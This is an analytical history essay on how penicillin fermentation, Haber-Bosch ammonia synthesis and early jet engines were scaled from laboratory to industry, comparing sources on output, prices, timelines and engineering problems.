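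After all this, penicillin was still a minute part of the liquid, which had to be concentrated more than 30,000 times, according to a 1944 Squibb advertisement in a National Library of Medicine exhibition. Companies kept the basic Oxford sequence of cold extraction and freeze drying, and adapted it to larger volumes. John L. Smith, a vice president of Pfizer, complained that "the mold is as temperamental as an opera singer" and that every later step was difficult too.

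Pfizer was then a small New York company that specialized in citric acid, which is used in soft drinks and canned food. Landecker (2015), in *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, recounts that the First World War disrupted exports of Italian citrus, and that in 1919 Pfizer began making the acid with a mold, *Aspergillus niger*. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, dates the company's use of deep fermentation for citric acid to 1923. Pfizer's staff therefore had long experience of keeping a mold productive in a stirred tank, controlling the acidity and recovering a chemical from the liquid. Others had worked on the technique too, and Bud (2011) describes a "vigorous prewar network of pioneers of deep fermentation." Penicillin production needed this skill as a complementary input, and sales of citric acid for soft drinks and canned food had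 already funded its development.

Smith, whose daughter had died of an infection, committed Pfizer to making penicillin in tanks. In August 1943 the company opened a pilot plant, a small production unit for working out problems before building a full factory. Its single 2,000-gallon tank soon supplied half of Pfizer's penicillin. In September Pfizer bought a nearby ice plant in Brooklyn. It converted the building in five months, installed 14 large tanks and opened the plant on March 1, 1944. By June the company was making 70 billion units a month, more than three times what the whole country had made in 1943.

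Landecker and the American Chemical Society both give 10,000 gallons as the size of the industry's large tanks. Some accounts give 34,000 gallons for the tanks at Pfizer's plant, but that figure is probably in liters, which would make it about 9,000 gallons.

The company first discussed penicillin with government officials in October 1941. The pilot plant opened 22 months later, and the full factory followed about six months after that. Most of the delay therefore came from finding a mold and a method that worked in a tank, and much less from construction.

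### Output and prices

The table uses the American Chemical Society's yearly totals, and assumes a million units per patient.

| Year | US output, in billions of units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | about 6,850 | 6.9 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million |

Other totals for 1944 and 1945 differ from these by 2 or 3 percent, too little to affect the argument. A more serious discrepancy appears in AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), which quotes a figure of 646 billion units "per year" for June 1945. The figure is almost certainly monthly, because output in 1945 averaged about 570 billion units a month. An annual total of 646 billion would mean output had fallen by more than half since 1944.

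Sources also disagree about when supply became adequate. Gaynes writes that there was enough for the Allied armed forces by September 1943, but that date is too early. That same month, BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943) cited the Army's surgeon general as saying that the country could treat only a few hundred cases a week. Production figures support his estimate, since output averaged less than 800 million units a week in the second half of 1943.

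The government's price for a million units of penicillin fell from $200 in 1943 to $6 in 1945, and the market price was below $1 by 1949. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* gives $20 a dose for July 1943 and 55 cents three years later, which is consistent with the government's prices if a dose means 100,000 units.

Between 1943 and 1945 the price fell 97 percent while cumulative output grew about 400-fold, or nearly nine doublings. The price therefore fell by about a third per doubling, a steep learning curve. The war caused the extra demand, which helps in testing whether producing more makes a product cheaper. But the figures cannot separate the effect of production experience from that of research, because better molds and tanks arrived in the same two years. Prices are also an imperfect measure of costs here, since the 1943 price was below the cost of production.

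Producers still faced shortages after adopting the tanks. Monthly output dropped after July 1945 because they ran short of corn steep liquor, a waste product that nobody had known what to do with in 1941.

### What the government did

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated American wartime research, brought companies and government scientists together in October 1941. Its officials promised that the companies could share information about penicillin without antitrust prosecution, though formal protection came only in December 1943. The office also paid universities to work on technical problems and arranged for the companies to receive Heatley's and Moyer's results.

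The War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial materials, took charge of expanding penicillin output in 1943. It examined more than 175 companies and chose 21, which received top priority for building materials and equipment. From July 1943 the board also decided who got the drug, and the armed forces took 85 percent of it in 1944. Ordinary American pharmacies could sell it from March 15, 1945.

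The government built six plants for $7.6 million and sold them to their operators after the war for $3.4 million. Companies built another 16 for $22.6 million. The government let them deduct $14.5 million of that from taxable profits over five years instead of the usual 12 to 15. At $6 per million units, the penicillin made in 1945 was worth about $41 million, more than the $30.2 million spent to build all 22 plants.

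The promise of sales may have mattered more than the money for buildings. Sampat reports that the government came to buy penicillin from any company that could show it was able to make the drug. Nobody held a patent on penicillin itself, and the government made companies share their methods, so a firm might have feared that competitors would copy its improvements. Subsidies, technical help and a guaranteed market made the work profitable anyway.

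These measures supported a process that was already improving. The work on corn steep liquor began before the United States entered the war, and the most productive mold came from a fruit market. Money and priority ratings could support a wider search and faster construction, but without a mold that grew well in tanks, the same spending would have gone toward growing mold in large numbers of bottles.

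### Waiting for a synthetic drug

Some companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because they expected chemists to find a way to make penicillin from simpler chemicals, as they already did with sulfa drugs. Cheap synthetic penicillin would have made the plants worthless.

The clearest case is Connaught Laboratories at the University of Toronto. When Florey visited in August 1941, its director, R. D. Defries, told him that the laboratories lacked space and that a plant would be a waste because synthesis would soon replace it. Two years later, Connaught agreed to start mass production at the Canadian government's request, and converting a building cost 1.2 million Canadian dollars. The American Chemical Society mentions that companies in the United States had the same worry, although more of them kept joining the effort. It is hard to tell how much the worry reduced output, because low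 yields and wartime shortages also discouraged investment.

The American government paid for both approaches. Swann describes research contracts from late 1943 with drug and chemical companies, including Merck, Pfizer and Squibb, and with Cornell and the University of Michigan. British chemists also worked on the problem. Nobody knew the molecule's structure, and in December 1943 Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* gave this as the reason synthesis was not yet possible. Edward Abraham at Oxford proposed the correct structure that year, with an unusual four-atom ring that breaks easily, but chemists argued about it until Dorothy Hodgkin confirmed it with X-rays in 1945.

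The wartime chemists synthesized only minute amounts of penicillin, and their program shrank once fermentation succeeded. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology synthesized a penicillin in 1957, after nine years of work. His method was unsuitable for mass production, and manufacturers still grow mold to make the drug. A company that began waiting for synthesis in 1941 would have waited 16 years for a process that could not compete with fermentation.

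Defries's forecast was wrong but reasonable, given what chemists had done with other drugs. The five-year tax deduction and the government's purchases probably helped, since they let a company recover much of its investment before a synthetic rival was likely to appear.

### Britain's slower move to tanks

British companies made penicillin in bottles and trays for almost the whole war. Their output in 1943 was 3.5 billion units, a sixth of the American total. Glaxo, the largest producer, opened its first tank plant in January 1946, and within nine months that plant had made more than all of Glaxo's bottle and tray plants had in 1945. British production in 1946 reached 30 billion units a week, close to the average American rate two years earlier.

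Kemball, Bishop had fermentation experience similar to Pfizer's, so a lack of skill does not explain the gap. The company made citric acid and had business ties with Pfizer. In early 1941 officials asked it for 10,000 imperial gallons of brew, but it could not take on the work. A year later it offered 200 gallons every ten days. Bombing and shortages of workers and materials held production back, and the company had trouble finding enough milk churns to ship the brew in. Pfizer could get the steel, labor and large building that Kemball, Bishop could not.

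Bottles also had the advantage that a producer could start with them at once. In mid-1943 Australia decided to make penicillin, and by December its troops in New Guinea were receiving it. It did not have full-size tanks until 1948. For a country that needed some penicillin immediately, copying a known method was sensible, even though it delayed the switch to a better one.

The delay cost Glaxo money after the war. In 1945 it agreed to pay Squibb and Merck 5 percent of its penicillin sales for their tank methods, and it paid almost £500,000 between 1946 and 1956.

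### Did deaths fall suddenly?

Penicillin cures syphilis, and American output of the drug rose almost 80-fold in a single year. Yet AI Impacts found no sudden fall in American syphilis death rates between 1916 and 2015 that equaled ten years of earlier progress, its threshold for a substantial jump. The largest fall equaled about five years of earlier progress and came around 1940, when there was almost no American penicillin. A national campaign of testing and treatment, which US Surgeon General Thomas Parran started in 1938, may explain part of that fall.

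Reported cases of syphilis fell by about 80 percent over 15 years, but again without a large jump. The biggest change, in 1944, equalled four years of progress at the earlier rate. This result is weaker because the series starts in 1941, which leaves only three years for estimating the earlier trend. The data on deaths have problems too. AI Impacts used software to read many values off a published graph and joined them to figures from another source, and the records before 1933 cover only some states.

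Penicillin was also unlikely to reduce syphilis deaths suddenly. Syphilis usually kills years after infection, so curing new cases reduces deaths slowly. The armed forces took most of the penicillin in 1944, leaving civilians enough for at most 250,000 courses of treatment across all diseases. Doctors also already had an effective drug treatment. AI Impacts cites a 1962 review in which arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed the course. But the course took about a year and could be dangerous, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin may have cured few patients whom the old drugs could not have cured, but its course took about eight days and far more people finished it.

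The study is good evidence that production can rise suddenly without a sudden fall in a national death rate. But it is hard to judge from it how much penicillin mattered, because it covers only one disease and a gradual effect can still be large. Other infections had no good treatment. Landecker reports that *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections killed about 80 percent of patients just before penicillin arrived.

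The effect was faster in military hospitals, partly because doctors changed how they worked. In North Africa in 1943, Florey advised surgeons to clean wounds and close them promptly. Prompt closure normally risked gas gangrene, a deadly infection of damaged tissue, but he relied on penicillin to prevent it. The War Office set up a course to train doctors in the new methods. Gas gangrene almost disappeared among Allied casualties in Western Europe in 1944 and 1945.

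Penicillin's effect on the health of whole populations is hard to separate from the effects of other improvements at the time. Sampat reviews a long dispute about why deaths from infectious disease fell. The demographer Thomas McKeown pointed out that the decline began well before antibiotics and credited better incomes, nutrition and public health. In a later review, David Cutler and colleagues attributed most of the decline after 1930 in industrialized countries to medical treatment, chiefly antibiotics, defined broadly to include sulfa drugs. Sulfa drugs alone added 0.4 to 0.8 years to American life expectancy from 1937 to 1943, before most civilians could get penicillin. The effect on incomes is even less certain. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the worldwide spread of antibiotics and other medical advances and found little evidence that longer lives raised economic growth per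 person, largely because populations also grew.

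## Ammonia synthesis: from laboratory apparatus to industrial plant

By 1900 several companies were already trying to make fertilizer from air, whereas few chemists in the 1930s saw a reason to purify penicillin. Plants need nitrogen, and air is mostly nitrogen, but crops can use it only after it has been fixed, or combined with other elements. Until 1914 nitrate mined in Chile supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer. Ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, can replace this nitrate, and manufacturers can also turn it into explosives. In July 1909 Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe in Germany, demonstrated a small apparatus that made ammonia continuously from the two gases. The German dye company BASF opened a factory based on this apparatus four years and two months later.

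### Why the reaction is awkward

The reaction is:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways. Ammonia forms and breaks up at the same time, and the mixture reaches equilibrium when the two rates match. The nitrogen molecule is very hard to split, so at low temperatures the gases hardly react. Heat speeds the reaction up, but because forming ammonia releases heat, a higher temperature shifts the equilibrium back toward the separate gases. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets chemists work at a lower temperature, but it does not change the equilibrium.

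Pressure does change it. Four molecules of gas become two, which take up half the space, so squeezing the mixture favors ammonia. At equilibrium:

(ammonia share)² ÷ (nitrogen share × hydrogen share³) = K × pressure²

K falls as the temperature rises. While ammonia is a tiny part of the mixture, the nitrogen and hydrogen shares hardly change, so the ammonia share rises in proportion to the pressure. At 1,000°C and ordinary air pressure, Haber found about 0.005 percent ammonia. At 200 times that pressure, the formula gives about 1 percent. Haber calculated that cooling the gas to 600°C at the higher pressure raises the share to about 8 percent (Travis, 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*).

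Haber knew that pressure would help, but at first he avoided it because the equipment was difficult. According to *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022), he changed his mind after a dispute with Walther Nernst, a leading physical chemist. In 1906 Nernst objected that Haber's figures did not fit his own new theory and urged him to repeat the measurements under pressure. Haber and his English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, repeated them at 30 atmospheres and confirmed the earlier results. They moved on to 200 atmospheres after learning that plants for liquefying air already used such pressures.

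### How recirculation makes a low yield acceptable

Suppose 8 of every 100 molecules leaving the reactor are ammonia and the other 92 are unreacted nitrogen and hydrogen. Making those 8 took 16 molecules of nitrogen and hydrogen, so 108 molecules went in and about 15 percent of them reacted. A factory that discarded the unreacted gas would waste about 85 percent of its hydrogen.

Haber and Le Rossignol instead cooled the gas until the ammonia became liquid, drained it off, and pumped the remaining gas back through the reactor with some fresh gas. If c is the share that reacts in each pass and f is the fraction of the unreacted gas that escapes before the next, then:

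share eventually converted = c ÷ [c + f × (1 − c)]

If 15 percent of the hydrogen and nitrogen reacts in each pass and 1 percent of the unreacted gas is lost before the next, 95 percent of the gas eventually becomes ammonia. If 10 percent is lost each time, only 64 percent does. Tight seals therefore matter more to the final yield than high conversion per pass. Modern plants convert only 15 to 25 percent per pass but about 97 percent overall, according to *Facilitating green ammonia manufacture under milder conditions*.

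At 15 percent conversion, the pump has to move almost seven kilograms of gas for every kilogram of ammonia, and all that gas has to be hot when it meets the catalyst. The two men reduced the fuel needed by using the hot gas leaving the reactor to warm the gas going in.

### The demonstration of July 1909

BASF sent Carl Bosch, Alwin Mittasch and the chief mechanic, Julius Kranz, to Karlsruhe to see the apparatus, which was less than a meter high. Bosch was a chemist who had also trained in metallurgy. A bolt failed under pressure, and Bosch left before Le Rossignol could repair it. Mittasch and Kranz stayed, and on July 2 they watched liquid ammonia drip from the apparatus.

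The apparatus ran for about five hours with catalysts of osmium and uranium. Historians differ on the pressure and temperature. Johnson gives about 175 atmospheres and 600 to 900°C, while Wolff (2019), in *Fritz Habers letzte Amtshandlung*, gives 200 atmospheres and 500 to 600°C. Haber and Le Rossignol's (1910) American patent, *Production of Ammonia*, gives 175 atmospheres and about 550°C, which matches Johnson's pressure and falls within Wolff's temperature range. *From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient plasma-based NOX synthesis* puts the output at 2 kilograms a day, or about 83 grams an hour.

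Even then, the head of BASF's research laboratory, August Bernthsen, preferred a rival method that used electric arcs to combine nitrogen with oxygen. It already worked in Norway, where waterfalls supplied the enormous amounts of electricity it needed. After much discussion, the board adopted Haber's method and assigned Bosch to scale it up.

### Replacing osmium

Osmium worked well as a catalyst, but there was hardly any of it. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) put the world's supply at a few kilograms; Johnson estimates several dozen. Finely divided osmium also turns to vapor on contact with air. Uranium was easier to buy, but traces of oxygen or water ruined it.

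Mittasch led the search for a substitute. His group built 24 identical test reactors, each holding about two grams of catalyst, and ran them day and night for years, because a catalyst had to be durable as well as effective. Johnson reports that the group could test 50 to 100 materials a week.

Mittasch found that iron worked about as well as osmium when it contained small amounts of certain other substances, eventually alumina and an alkali. Chemists had already tried iron and found it disappointing, but they had used it as pure as they could get it. Haber wrote to BASF that after hundreds of trials with pure iron, it "finally worked in an impure state."

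Mittasch demonstrated a mixed catalyst of this quality in January 1910, six months after the visit to Karlsruhe. Travis counts more than 2,000 experiments before the group settled on iron, and Bosch gives a total of 20,000 over the following years. No theory could have replaced these experiments. Bosch's chemists guessed early on that the additives formed a skeleton that protected the iron's surface, but they took many more years to explain the effect properly.

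### The reactors that burst

The small test reactors had cool outer walls and gave little trouble. For the first production trial, BASF used two steel tubes with walls 3 centimeters thick, heated them from outside and kept them in a reinforced concrete chamber. Both burst after 80 hours. Bosch remarked that the world's supply of osmium would have been lost if the tubes had contained it.

The engineers first suspected nitrogen, which can make iron brittle, but chemical analysis showed none in the damaged metal. Bosch then examined the steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers rarely did at the time. Steel gets much of its strength from carbon, and the carbon-rich grains had disappeared from the inside of the tubes. Hot hydrogen under pressure had seeped into the wall and combined with the carbon to form methane, which became trapped and cracked the metal from within.

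Other materials were no better. Copper became completely permeable to gas after 40 hours. Insulating the inside of the wall failed too, because compressed hydrogen filled the pores of the insulation and carried heat through it.

Bosch concluded that he could not keep hydrogen out of hot steel, so he had to make it harmless. A reactor wall has to hold in the gas and withstand its pressure, and he gave each job to a separate part. A thin lining of soft, low-carbon steel held in the gas, and a strong outer shell withstood the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped slowly through the lining, but it escaped along grooves on the lining's outer surface and through small holes drilled in the shell before it could build up pressure and attack the shell. The lining eventually became brittle, but the shell supported it, and workers could replace it.

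BASF tested a lined reactor four meters high in March 1911. During longer runs, the external heating weakened the shells until they buckled and cracked, which caused a series of heavy explosions. Engineers then heated the reactor from inside by burning a little of the hydrogen, a method they used until 1922. Larger reactors made heating easier, because beyond a certain size the reaction produced enough heat to keep itself going. BASF also developed chromium and tungsten steels that resisted hydrogen, and used them for parts that were awkward to line.

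### Hydrogen, compressors and instruments

Hydrogen was the largest part of ammonia's cost. Each ton of ammonia contains about 176 kilograms of it, so a plant making 20 tons a day needs roughly 39,000 cubic meters of hydrogen at ordinary pressure. BASF had enough for its experiments as a by-product of making chlorine, but every known method of making more was too expensive or left too many impurities. The company developed its own process:

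1. Steam passes over glowing coke and produces hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
2. More steam and a catalyst convert most of the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and additional hydrogen.
3. Water under pressure washes out the carbon dioxide.
4. A copper solution absorbs the remaining carbon monoxide, about 2 percent of the gas, which would otherwise poison the iron catalyst.

Existing compressors were small and built for air. They leaked, which mattered little with air, but leaking hydrogen wasted money and could explode. They also ran for no more than half a day without stopping, and a stoppage anywhere halted the whole ammonia plant, which then took hours to recover. Bosch's engineers spent years testing designs and eventually built 3,000-horsepower machines that ran for six months at a time.

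Nobody sold the instruments BASF needed either, so its staff built recorders for the flow and density of the gas, and later a detector that sounded an alarm if oxygen reached a dangerous level. The company also made many of its own valves and fittings. According to BASF's *Science around us* (2013), the company opened the chemical industry's first materials testing facility in 1912.

### Oppau and the wartime expansion

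The factory at Oppau, near BASF's main works in Ludwigshafen, began production on September 9, 1913. The table compares Travis's figures for its output with the 2 kilograms a day that the laboratory apparatus produced.

| Date | Plant | Tons of ammonia a day | Multiple of the laboratory output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | Oppau | 20 | 10,000 |
| Soon afterward | Oppau | 30 | 15,000 |
| Early 1917 | Oppau | 250 | 125,000 |
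| 1918 | Oppau and Leuna | 650 | 325,000 |

*Electrochemical Synthesis of Ammonia* gives the plant's output at opening as only 5 tons a day, which would make the first multiple 2,500. Travis's figure seems more likely for 1913, since he also cites an account of 600 tons a month.

In 1913 the new plant provided less than 2 percent of the nitrogen Germany used, while Chilean nitrate provided 52 percent and gasworks by-products 41 percent. Then the war created a sudden demand for explosives, and from December 1914 the British navy cut Germany off from Chile. In January 1915 the government agreed to subsidize a large expansion with 6 million marks. Explosives required concentrated nitric acid, which BASF began making from its ammonia in May 1915 with another catalyst from Mittasch's laboratory.

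BASF began building a second factory, at Leuna in central Germany, in May 1916, and it shipped its first ammonia 11 months later. Oppau had opened 30 months after the successful reactor test of March 1911. Leuna was faster even though its initial capacity was about five times Oppau's first output. Wartime priority must explain some of the difference, but BASF also had a working design to copy.

Germany relied on calcium cyanamide as well as synthetic ammonia to stay in the war. By the end, factories were making almost 600,000 tons a year of this older nitrogen compound in electric furnaces. That contained roughly 130,000 tons of nitrogen, compared with about 195,000 tons a year from Oppau and Leuna at their 1918 rate.

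### Why the first plant took only four years

Oppau opened almost a year before the war, so wartime urgency cannot explain the project's speed. Bosch's account suggests that the speed came from how BASF organized the work. The company started work on the catalyst, the hydrogen and the reactor at the same time, so the wait depended on the slowest of the three, which was probably the reactor. A faster catalyst search would have saved little time, since Mittasch had a good catalyst more than a year before Bosch had a reactor that could survive using it. The reactor problems appeared one after another, because nobody could discover that the shells would buckle until the lining let the reactors run long enough.

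This approach required a company that could pay for several large research programs before it had anything to sell. BASF had already spent 17 years developing synthetic indigo dye. It knew about industrial catalysts from making sulfuric acid, and it employed Bosch, a metallurgist, when its steel failed. Because one company ran all the programs, there was also no risk that one firm would perfect a catalyst while another gave up on the reactor.

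BASF had an existing market for Oppau's ammonia once it was turned into ammonium sulfate, a fertilizer. German farmers already bought 460,000 tons of it a year from gasworks, and they could use the new supply without changing anything else.

The four-year figure also depends on counting from an unusually complete demonstration, in which Haber's apparatus already recirculated the gas and recovered its heat. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier had patented a high-pressure synthesis in 1901 but stopped work when his equipment exploded. Counted from his patent, the lag to Oppau was 12 years.

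### Slow copying and slower effects

No other country matched the German plants during the war. Travis attributes this to the difficulty of the technology, but the Allies also had less need of it because their ships could still reach Chile. BASF made copying harder by restricting what Haber could publish. The printed version of his 1910 lecture described high pressure and osmium but left out the iron catalyst, and the detailed report that he and Le Rossignol prepared in 1909 did not appear until 1913. A chemist who followed the lecture would have had a process that depended on a few kilograms of osmium, whereas researchers at Columbia University were able to grow penicillin within weeks of reading the Oxford team's article. France obtained the right to use the ammonia patent only in the peace negotiations at Versailles. According to heise online's *180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the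 Haber-Bosch process*, Bosch conceded it to keep Oppau and Leuna open.

Output doubled much less often after the war. German production doubled about five times between 1913 and 1918, or once a year. The Haber-Bosch process now supplies 96 percent of a world output of 176 million tons a year. Reaching that level from Germany's 1918 output took between nine and ten more doublings over about a century, or roughly one every 11 years.

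Almost 80 percent of ammonia now goes into fertilizer, and *Diversification of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Processes* cites an estimate that this fertilizer helps grow half of the world's food. The 1918 plants made less than 0.2 percent of today's output, so any effect on this scale must have come decades after Oppau opened. Farmers could partly compensate for losing the process with manure, nitrogen-fixing crops and more land, so its loss would not necessarily starve half of humanity. *Stabilizing active N species on support for enhancing ammonia synthesis* credits industrial ammonia with more than doubling agricultural productivity over the past century. That gives ammonia too much credit, because better seeds, irrigation and machinery spread over the same period, and high-yielding crops need water as well as fertilizer.

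## Jet engines: waiting for metals that survive the heat

Bosch protected his ammonia reactors from hot hydrogen by dividing the work between a lining and an outer shell, but a jet engine's turbine blade has to withstand hot gas and carry a heavy load at the same time. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930, and the first jet fighters entered service in 1944. Unsuitable metals caused part of the delay, but other problems mattered more in the early years.

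### How a turbojet works

A turbojet burns fuel continuously in a stream of air:

1. The compressor draws in air and squeezes it.
2. The combustor burns fuel in the air, which heats it and makes it expand.
3. The hot gas pushes through the blades of the turbine and spins it. The turbine drives the compressor through a shaft.
4. The gas leaves through the nozzle much faster than it came in, and pushes the engine forward.

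The engine is useful only if the hot gas can do more work than the compressor uses up:

net work = turbine efficiency × ideal turbine work − ideal compressor work ÷ compressor efficiency

Compressing a kilogram of air at 15°C to four times its pressure ideally takes about 140 kilojoules. The work the gas can do as it expands again is proportional to its absolute temperature, about 269 kilojoules at 550°C and 351 at 800°C. Heating the gas more therefore increases the turbine's work without increasing the compressor's. The table gives the net work in kilojoules per kilogram of air.

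| Gas temperature | Compressor and turbine both 65% efficient | Both 80% efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 550°C | −40 | 40 |
| 800°C | 13 | 106 |

At 800°C and 65 percent efficiency, the compressor takes 215 of the 228 kilojoules that the turbine produces, so an engine with a slightly worse turbine couldn't keep itself turning.

This was the main objection to gas turbines when Whittle began. *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (Whittle, 1945) recalls that critics took the low efficiencies of existing machines for granted, and that the general view was that his compressor would be lucky to reach 65 percent, while he assumed 80 percent. He also saw that the problem was easier in an aircraft. Air at high altitude is cold and takes less work to compress. At −56°C, the best case in the table rises from 106 to 149. The aircraft's forward speed also does some of the compression, and turbine losses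 affect only the part of the expansion that drives the compressor.

### Why the blades stretch

Hot metal under a steady load slowly stretches, even when the load is far too small to break it at once. Engineers call this creep. It speeds up sharply as the metal gets hotter, and by common rules of thumb an extra 10 to 30°C halves a blade's life.

Turbine blades face the harshest conditions because they are both very hot and heavily loaded. The combustor is hotter but doesn't spin, and the compressor spins in much cooler air. Whittle designed his first engine to turn 17,750 times a minute, with the middle of each turbine blade seven inches from the center of the shaft. At that speed, a blade pulls outward with a force about 63,000 times its own weight. If it stretches too far, it scrapes the casing or snaps.

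### From the patent to the first fighters

| Date | Event | Years since the patent application |
|---|---|---|
| January 1930 | Whittle applies for his patent | 0 |
| April 1937 | His first engine runs under its own power | 7 |
| August 1939 | A Heinkel aircraft makes the first turbojet flight, in Germany | 10 |
| May 1941 | A Whittle engine flies in Britain | 11 |
| July 1944 | The British Meteor enters service and the German Me 262 begins combat flights | 14 |

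The physicist Hans von Ohain developed the German engine of 1939 after taking his idea to the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel.

Nobody built Whittle's engine for the first six years. The Air Ministry turned it down because it thought the practical difficulties of a gas turbine were too great. Engine companies mostly agreed, and the Depression was a bad time to propose something expensive. Whittle let the patent lapse. The patent had been public since April 1931, and according to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, German trade officials in London bought copies and sent them to research institutes and manufacturers at home. If that is right, engineers in Britain and Germany could read the idea for years and did not act on it, so the doubt was not limited to British officials.

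Two former RAF officers persuaded Whittle to try again in 1935. They formed Power Jets with him in March 1936, starting with £2,000. The engineering firm British Thomson-Houston got the order for the engine that June and had it running ten months later. If work had started earlier, the engine would probably have run sooner, but the tests showed how much work would have remained.

### What went wrong in 1937

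Whittle's targets for every major part of the engine exceeded existing practice. He wanted a single compressor stage to raise the pressure fourfold, though as far as he knew nobody had exceeded a factor of two and a half. Most of the oil-burner firms he approached thought his combustor requirements were far too strict.

Whittle had planned to test the compressor, combustor and turbine separately, but decided that this would be too slow and expensive, so he built a complete engine straight away. It started at the first attempt, then accelerated out of control because fuel had leaked unnoticed into the combustor and formed a pool. This happened several times, and Whittle writes that people nearby ran away.

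Combustion was so poor that above 8,500 revolutions a minute, extra fuel seemed to burn only behind the turbine. The compressor delivered much less pressure than expected and at one point rubbed against its casing. Faults were also harder to isolate in a complete engine, because uneven flow from the compressor disturbed the flame. After many changes the engine reached 13,600 revolutions a minute, 77 percent of its design speed. The work a compressor does on each kilogram of air rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the compressor was doing only about 59 percent of the work per kilogram that Whittle intended.

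He listed four main defects: an inefficient compressor, bad combustion, heat from the combustor warming the incoming air, and friction in the passage leading to the turbine. The blades were made of an existing heat-resistant steel called Stayblade, and none of the defects was a failure of that metal. A better metal would still have helped by allowing hotter gas, which can make up for an inefficient compressor, but it would not have fixed the bad combustion.

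British officials had largely stopped doubting jet engines by February 1940, when the government decided to produce them, 15 months before one of Whittle's engines first flew. Funding remained tighter than in Germany. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, reports that Power Jets received £1.3 million from the government between 1939 and the end of 1943, while the German Air Ministry planned in early 1939 to spend the equivalent of about £2.3 million on jet and rocket engines in 1940 and 1941 alone. He adds that British officials supported jets only as long as they did not interfere with piston engines.

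The division of work also caused delays. Power Jets wanted to lead the design while other companies did the manufacturing. This would have slowed the exchange between designers and production engineers that volume manufacturing required, as Russell explains in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a review of the historian Hermione Giffard's book of the same name.

### Nickel alloys and hollow blades

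As engines ran hotter and for longer, creep became a more serious limit. Britain responded with Nimonic 80, an alloy of about three-quarters nickel and one-fifth chromium, with a little titanium and aluminum. (Budrass gives the nickel content as about 50 percent, which is too low.) The titanium and aluminum combine with nickel to form tiny particles, which obstruct the internal movements that let the metal stretch.

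Soviet engineers learned how hard such an alloy was to replace when they copied a Rolls-Royce engine, the Derwent, in 1947. They had a complete working design and made the drawings fairly quickly, but matching the alloy, Nimonic 80, took longer. The substitute they found could stand the heat but did not resist creep.

Germany's main jet engine was the Jumo 004, made by the aircraft and engine company Junkers. The first version ran in October 1940 and used nickel, cobalt and molybdenum freely. Junkers then redesigned it for production to use much less of these metals. Ordinary steel with an aluminum coating replaced better alloys in the combustor. The blades were made of Tinidur, an alloy with 30 percent nickel, and later of Cromadur, which has almost none. Cromadur still contained 12 percent chromium, so the redesign reduced nickel use far more than chromium use.

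Later blades were also hollow, and air from the compressor flowed through them, keeping the metal cooler than the gas around it. This cooling may have made little difference during the war. *Early German gas turbine development*, an essay by a doctoral researcher posted on an aviation forum, states that the only version of the engine to power aircraft in combat had solid blades.

Vibration caused one of the 004's most serious delays. Turbine blades kept breaking in 1943, and the engineers searched for defects in the metal. In December Max Bentele, a vibration specialist from Heinkel's engine program, found that the engine's normal running speeds made the blades resonate. Junkers shortened the blades by a millimeter, tapered them more and lowered the engine's top speed from 9,000 to 8,700 revolutions a minute. Full production began early in 1944.

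The British engine in this comparison is the Rolls-Royce Welland, which powered the first Meteors.

| | Welland | Jumo 004B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between overhauls | 150 | 25 |
| Hours of labor to build one | Many times the Jumo's | 700 |
| All jet engines built in that country by 1945 | 745 | About 6,500 |

If creep alone had set both overhaul intervals, a difference of only about 25 to 80°C in the temperature the blades could stand would explain the sixfold gap, by the rules of thumb above. Other accounts put the 004's life anywhere from 10 to 50 hours, partly because a careful pilot could make it last longer by not opening the throttle too quickly, which overheated the blades.

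The United States had built 296 jet engines based on the British design by 1945, according to IMechE's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*. German output came very late. Junkers made 234 of its 004B engines in the second quarter of 1944 and 894 in the third, so roughly four-fifths of the total of about 6,000 came after September.

### Shortage or cheap production?

Giffard (2018), in *What is technical success?*, argues that the jet was a cheap and fairly simple replacement for piston engines, which were complicated and expensive to make. In her view, German officials knowingly gave up reliability, performance and even safety to get jets in the air quickly and in large numbers. The usual account is instead that Germany had an excellent design and was crippled by a lack of nickel.

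The labor figures support Giffard. Russell cites her estimate of 3,000 hours for a piston engine, more than four times the 004's 700, although BMW had cut the time for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war. Workers could fold and weld hollow blades from sheet metal with little training. Many of the workers were prisoners. The Deutsches Museum puts the number of 004Bs made in the underground Mittelwerk at about 2,400. Giffard argues that Germany made so many jets partly because it could produce them in concentration camps.

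The jet engines also needed very little nickel. The forum essay calculates that all the Jumo 004s together used about 40 metric tons, less than 0.4 percent of Germany's supply in 1944. Even the wildly optimistic plan to build 83,000 jet engines by January 1946 would have needed only about 820 tons with solid Tinidur blades. A piston engine used about 50 kilograms of nickel by the essay's rough estimate, compared with under 7 for a 004. Germany therefore had enough nickel for better blades. But Krupp, the steelmaker, had decided before the war not to introduce a version of Tinidur with 60 percent nickel, because it expected a shortage.

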